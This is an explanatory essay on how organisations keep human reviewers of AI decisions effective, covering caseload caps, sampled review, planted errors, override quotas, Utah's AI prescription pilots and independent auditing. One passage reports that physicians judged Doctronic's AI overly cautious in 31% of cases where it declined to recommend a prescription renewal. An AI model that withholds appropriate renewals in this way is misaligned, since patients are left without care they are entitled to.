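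Board directors who read only a report the chief executive has approved, and hear only from staff the chief executive can dismiss, will tend to agree with the chief executive. To add much to the chief executive's judgment, they need their own access to test results and to the people who ran the tests.

Veto holders can also have bad incentives. Someone who gets blamed for every accident but never for a delay will object too often, as a doctor might order too many scans. Delays also harm people if they hold up a useful medicine or a defence against cyberattacks. OpenAI's leaders write in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A veto that slowed one company for years could give its less careful competitors more influence and a larger share of the market.

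A company can combine the two approaches. One named executive would make and sign for each decision, and an independent body, whose members that executive could not appoint or remove, would have a veto over catastrophic risks. Anthropic comes close to this when its case for a release depends on competitors' risks, and OpenAI's board can already reverse a decision. Directors at both companies still depend on employees to tell them when a safety assessment is wrong. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect those who report them. The three OpenAI researchers wrote to the company's board committee after losing their jobs.

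## Which changes help reviewers catch and correct errors?

Protection from dismissal helps a reviewer who has found a problem but fears reporting it. It does little for a loan officer who has two minutes per file, or for a reviewer whose attention has faded. An organisation therefore has to know why its reviewers miss errors, or fail to act on them, before it can choose a remedy.

### Fewer files, or better-chosen ones

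Capping caseloads directly addresses a shortage of time. At the online marketplace, where a proper check takes ten minutes and reviewers work seven hours a day, the cap would be 42 listings per reviewer per day. The right cap depends on the judgment involved. The EDPS points out that confirming a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. The best evidence that time matters is that the patent examiners searched less when they had less time, but this doesn't show how much a cap would help elsewhere.

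Under the cap, ten reviewers could check 420 of the day's 1,200 listings, so the marketplace would have to delay the other 780, publish them unchecked or hire more reviewers. If it keeps the same publishing deadline and staff, it has in effect decided to publish them unchecked.

The marketplace can catch more errors with the same reviewers by having them check the listings that look riskiest, such as electrical goods from new sellers. Suppose 36 of the day's 60 errors are among the 420 riskiest-looking listings. Reviewers who spent ten minutes on each of those would catch about 29 errors, compared with 17 if they spent the same time on 420 random listings and 18 if they glanced at all 1,200.

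The reviewers would then learn nothing about the other 780. This is most dangerous when the AI's confidence determines which cases look risky, because a confident mistake, perhaps like the misread invoice in the electrician's file, never reaches a reviewer. The EDPS recommends more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, but also samples that represent different groups of people. If the marketplace moved 40 of its daily checks to randomly chosen low-risk listings, it would catch about two fewer errors a day, but those checks would reveal about five errors in a five-day week that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

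Reviewers may also find it easier to be careful when they check only selected outputs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or the system's known weaknesses. These workshops were about how people experience oversight, so they are better evidence about motivation than about accuracy.

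### Utah's staged review of acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a form of review that becomes lighter as an AI system handles more patients. In a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, the company Nolla Health lets the system issue initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

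The early stages can establish only a limited amount because they cover few prescriptions. If a system makes a serious error in 3% of cases, there is still about a one in 20 chance that the physicians will find none in the first 100 prescriptions. Over 500 prescriptions, a system with a serious error rate of 0.6% would have the same chance of showing none. Both calculations assume that the physicians notice every error.

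Sampling finds rare errors slowly. If the service issued 1,000 prescriptions a week and physicians read 50 of them, a mistake affecting one patient in 200 would appear in just over one in five weekly samples. On average, more than 20 patients would have received the wrong treatment by the time a physician saw the first case.

Delayed review may be acceptable for acne creams. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Most mistakes should therefore be mild and reversible. The same schedule would be a poor fit for chemotherapy doses, because a mistake could cause permanent harm before anyone reviewed it.

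The pilot also depends on people with a stake in its success. Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the physician team that oversees it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its own service, but also provides for data to go to state-vetted outside auditors. Those auditors could check whether the company's physicians are finding the errors they should.

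### Making disagreement cheaper

NaviHealth's case managers needed more than extra time, because they often saw a problem but expected to be penalised for acting on it. An employer can reduce that fear by no longer scoring staff on agreement with the AI. For example, NaviHealth could have treated a patient's early return to hospital as a bad sign instead of counting the unused days towards the target. The argument for this change is that such targets appear to do harm, but nobody has measured how much NaviHealth's reviews would have improved without one.

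A speed target can discourage reviewers from overriding the AI, just as an agreement target can. Suppose a bank sets loan officers a quota of files and requires a 20-minute report for each override. An officer could review ten files in the time each report takes. If the bank keeps both requirements, it would have to count each report as ten files towards the quota to avoid discouraging overrides.

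Employers can also promise not to punish people who override in good faith. The EDPS considers this essential, because operators can't use their authority if they fear open or unspoken consequences. In the override model, the hospital doctor needed to be 70% sure that the AI was wrong before overriding it. If the hospital removed the whole penalty for unnecessary recalls (*R* = 0), the doctor's threshold would fall to 10%, which matches the hospital's own. The promise fails if managers still judge the doctor by the monthly recall figures.

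The EDPS also warns against making reviewers scapegoats when a system fails, and wants organisations to ask why their procedures and alerts failed to catch the error. This is fairer to reviewers, but a hospital that stopped holding anyone to account could make matters worse. If it cut both of the doctor's losses to a tenth (*A* = 1 and *R* = 2) while an override still took 1 unit of effort, the threshold would rise to 100%, and only conscience would give the doctor a reason to override. The hospital could avoid this by excusing honest mistakes, whether the doctor wrongly accepted or wrongly overrode the AI, but not a failure to open the scan. Some of the accountability experiments support keeping that duty, since students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their decisions.

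An employer can make accepting an AI's recommendation as much work as rejecting it without adding to the total paperwork. Suppose reviewers handle 1,200 files, override the AI on 48 and spend five minutes explaining each override, or four hours in total. Their employer could instead pick 48 files at random after the reviewers have decided, and ask them to explain those decisions, whether they accepted or overrode the AI's recommendation. The writing would still take four hours, but overriding would no longer bring extra work.

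Judges in Kentucky needed only a few words to reject the state's advice and did so in about half of cases, which suggests that people use overrides when they are easy. Easy overrides also let reviewers act on prejudice. Reviewers may learn to fill their explanations with stock phrases, so someone has to compare a few of the explanations with the case files.

### Planting errors

Reviewers who have time and nothing to fear still miss errors. An employer can measure how many they miss by planting errors in the work they review. In security screening, Threat Image Projection inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends the technique to keep people alert. The results also show the share of planted threats that screeners detect.

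With that rate, the marketplace's managers could have estimated how often the AI was wrong. They knew only that reviewers approved 98.5% of its recommendations. If false alarms are rare, the AI's error rate is roughly the share of recommendations that reviewers reject divided by the share of errors they catch. The table shows this calculation for two teams that each approve 98.5% of 1,200 listings.

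| | Rushed team | Careful team |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 200 | 60 (30%) | 160 (80%) |
| Real errors caught per day | 18 | 18 |
| Estimated error rate of the AI | 5% | 1.9% |
| Estimated real errors missed per day | 42 | 4 or 5 |

Both teams catch 18 real errors a day, so a manager can tell them apart only by their results on the planted errors. This requires a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors overall could easily catch anywhere from 40% to 80% of 20 planted ones, so a manager will learn more about a whole team than about one person.

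The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. An employer that plants only obvious mistakes may overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. But reviewers can miss obvious errors too. In Anthropic's test, only 13.6% of professional testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

Planting errors also changes how reviewers behave. If one real file in 1,000 contains an error and the employer plants an error in one of every 50, reviewers meet about 20 times as many errors as before and will probably pay more attention. This helps while the planting continues, but the catch rate measured during that time would overstate what reviewers catch once it stops. The employer must also remove every planted error before it affects a real customer or patient.

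Practising on past failures before they start can help reviewers. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Explanations of the AI's reasoning are less dependable. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research that found well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance, so an employer should test its explanations with both right and wrong recommendations.

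### Override rates, and why a quota backfires

Override rates are easier to collect than planted-error results, but they need a baseline. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, is an example. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the request. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

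This way of counting can turn objections into approvals, but not the reverse. A fairer test would also send some approvals to a second physician who has not seen the first one's verdict. That might show that some approvals were too lenient, just as some objections seem to have been too strict.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation by state officials, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary differences of opinion. But even when two doctors and an AI system agree, all three can be wrong. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued similarly in a joint letter to Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to work independently.

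Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the reviewer has already seen the AI's answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, discusses 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. The review treats this figure as a measure of agreement rather than accuracy because the clinicians could see the list.

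The seriousness of disagreements matters as well as their number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated the early disagreements between physicians and its AI from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Disagreements can also help improve a system. Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to recommend renewal, and the company said it could adjust the system accordingly.

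A sudden fall in overrides, or a large gap in override rates between reviewers with similar files, is a good reason to re-examine some decisions. Requiring a minimum number of overrides, to prove that reviewers are thinking for themselves, could introduce errors or leave them uncorrected. Suppose the bank required loan officers to override 5% of recommendations, or 10 of the day's 200. If the AI were wrong about only four applicants, an officer who found all four would still have to override six sound recommendations. If it were wrong about 20, the officer could stop looking after finding ten.

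Officers would also tend to choose overrides that nobody would question, such as small changes to minor cases. If developers then trained the AI on those overrides, it would learn from changes that fixed no errors. An override quota would penalise loan officers for agreeing with the AI even when it was right, just as NaviHealth's target penalised case managers for departing from a prediction even when it was wrong.

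### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who reads the AI's recommendation first may look for reasons to agree. The EDPS therefore suggests that auditors consider whether reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the system's answer, as some radiologists do. In the Berlin experiments, people checked less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, which gives some reason to expect that recording a judgment first would help.

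Asking people to commit to an answer first could backfire by making good advice harder to accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have clung to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct advice that contradicted it. They didn't test this explanation, or the effect of asking physicians to commit to an answer first.

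Suppose a physician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 30 of every 100 cases, with the AI right in about 22 of those and the physician in about 8. A physician who always kept their own first answer would therefore be right less often than one who always deferred to the AI.

The disagreements are still useful, because those 30 cases contain three-quarters of the AI's errors. The hospital could send those cases to a specialist or order another test. Recording a first view therefore works better for choosing cases to study more closely than for settling them. It also takes nearly as long as working without the AI, so a hospital might reserve it for difficult cases and a random sample of the rest.

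### Separating deciders from auditors

Some errors, such as a bias against self-employed applicants, show up only across many files. The legal scholar Johann Laux distinguishes people who can shape a decision from those who audit it afterwards. The loan officer is in the first group because they could have changed the bank's initial answer, while someone who re-examines refused applications months later is in the second. Nolla's physicians move from the first group to the second when the AI starts issuing prescriptions by itself.

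People in either group may lack skill or have bad incentives. A loan officer may fear a reprimand, for example, while an outside auditor may go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. In 2023, Laux proposed "institutionalised distrust" as a response to both problems. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that citizens can reasonably trust a government whose elections, courts and divided powers guard against officials who fail or cheat. The EDPS sets out six principles from the proposal, and the table applies them to the bank.

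| Principle | What the bank could do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Explain why it needs the system and test whether officers catch its errors | The bank tests only easy cases |
| Periodic mandates | Change its auditor every few years | The new auditor knows less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Have several people judge disputed refusals | They copy the most confident member |
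| Limited powers | Keep auditors separate from the team that runs the system | The auditors can't get the data they need |
| Accountability in law | Let applicants challenge poor oversight | Applicants can't afford to sue |
| Transparency | State whether officers read the full file | Applicants don't understand the disclosure |

Justification resembles Green's demand for evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. Utah learned the value of early scrutiny from the Doctronic pilot. The state's medical licensing board said it heard about the project only after launch, and called for its immediate suspension. Nolla worked with the board before launching.

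Laux designed the principles mainly for public institutions. He expects them to improve incentives more reliably than competence, and rotating auditors could reduce competence. The EDPS adds that the approach may fail where an organisation's norms are biased. For example, several independent reviewers who share their employer's view of a good borrower may make the same unfair decision.

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency described a related idea, "effective challenge", in their 2011 guidance on the models that banks rely on. It means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed, and it depends on their incentives, competence and influence. For the loan system, the bank would need a team that gains nothing from the system's success, knows how to test it on self-employed applicants and can make managers fix or suspend it.

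The team needs skill, independence and power to be effective. A skilled and independent team changes nothing if managers can ignore its report, while a powerful team that doesn't understand the model may stop the wrong one. This is a supervisory principle, not an experimental finding. It also applies to the model as a whole, so it could prevent many future mistaken refusals without helping the electrician in time.

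The electrician knows that the customer eventually paid the invoice, but the officer and the auditor don't. The EDPS recommends giving affected people simple ways to report errors and appeal, and telling them what changed as a result. If 50 self-employed applicants reported the same mistake, the bank would have found a fault that it couldn't see in any single file. But few people appeal, as the insurance cases illustrate, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the system works.

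### When a person is the wrong safeguard

All of these remedies assume that a person can recognise the error with reasonable effort. Automatic checks are better than human review when somebody can specify in advance what must never happen. Nolla's AI cannot prescribe a drug that isn't on its approved list, even if the physician on duty is tired. Doctronic says its system checks for dangerous drug combinations at every renewal. Such checks cover every case, not just a sample, but they catch only the errors that their designers anticipated. An approved list of acne creams would not stop the AI from mistaking another skin disease for acne.

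Automatic checks can also be better where people tend to make the AI's answers worse. GPT-4's score of 92% without a physician shows that an employer can't assume the AI and a reviewer together will do better than the AI alone, so the employer has to test both arrangements. The score came from written cases, so it doesn't show that the model could have treated patients alone.

Sometimes it is better not to use the system at all. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) would reject tools that infer job applicants' emotions, rather than rely on human review to reduce the risk. A recruiter can't correct a score that doesn't measure anything real.

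An AI system that works well may still not be worth using once its owner pays for proper review. Suppose a clerk needs 12 minutes to decide an application unaided and two minutes to approve an AI recommendation without checking it properly. The system appears to save ten minutes per application. If a review that finds the AI's errors takes ten minutes in total, the true saving is only two minutes, before the licence fee.

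Lower caseloads and independent auditors cost the deployer money. Reviewing only a sample of cases costs less, but leaves more of the risk with people whose cases aren't reviewed. Rejecting a system can also hurt the people it would have served. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues some patients would otherwise face long waits or go without care, and that the service starts at $4.99 a month. Someone with no dermatologist nearby might reasonably accept sampled review at that price.

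Utah has made Nolla bear some of the cost of mistakes. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's outputs. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. The state's presentation lists clearer liability terms among the improvements to the Doctronic pilot. Even clear liability helps only patients who connect their injury with the AI's decision, and someone whose acne cream doesn't work may never ask whether a physician looked at the prescription.
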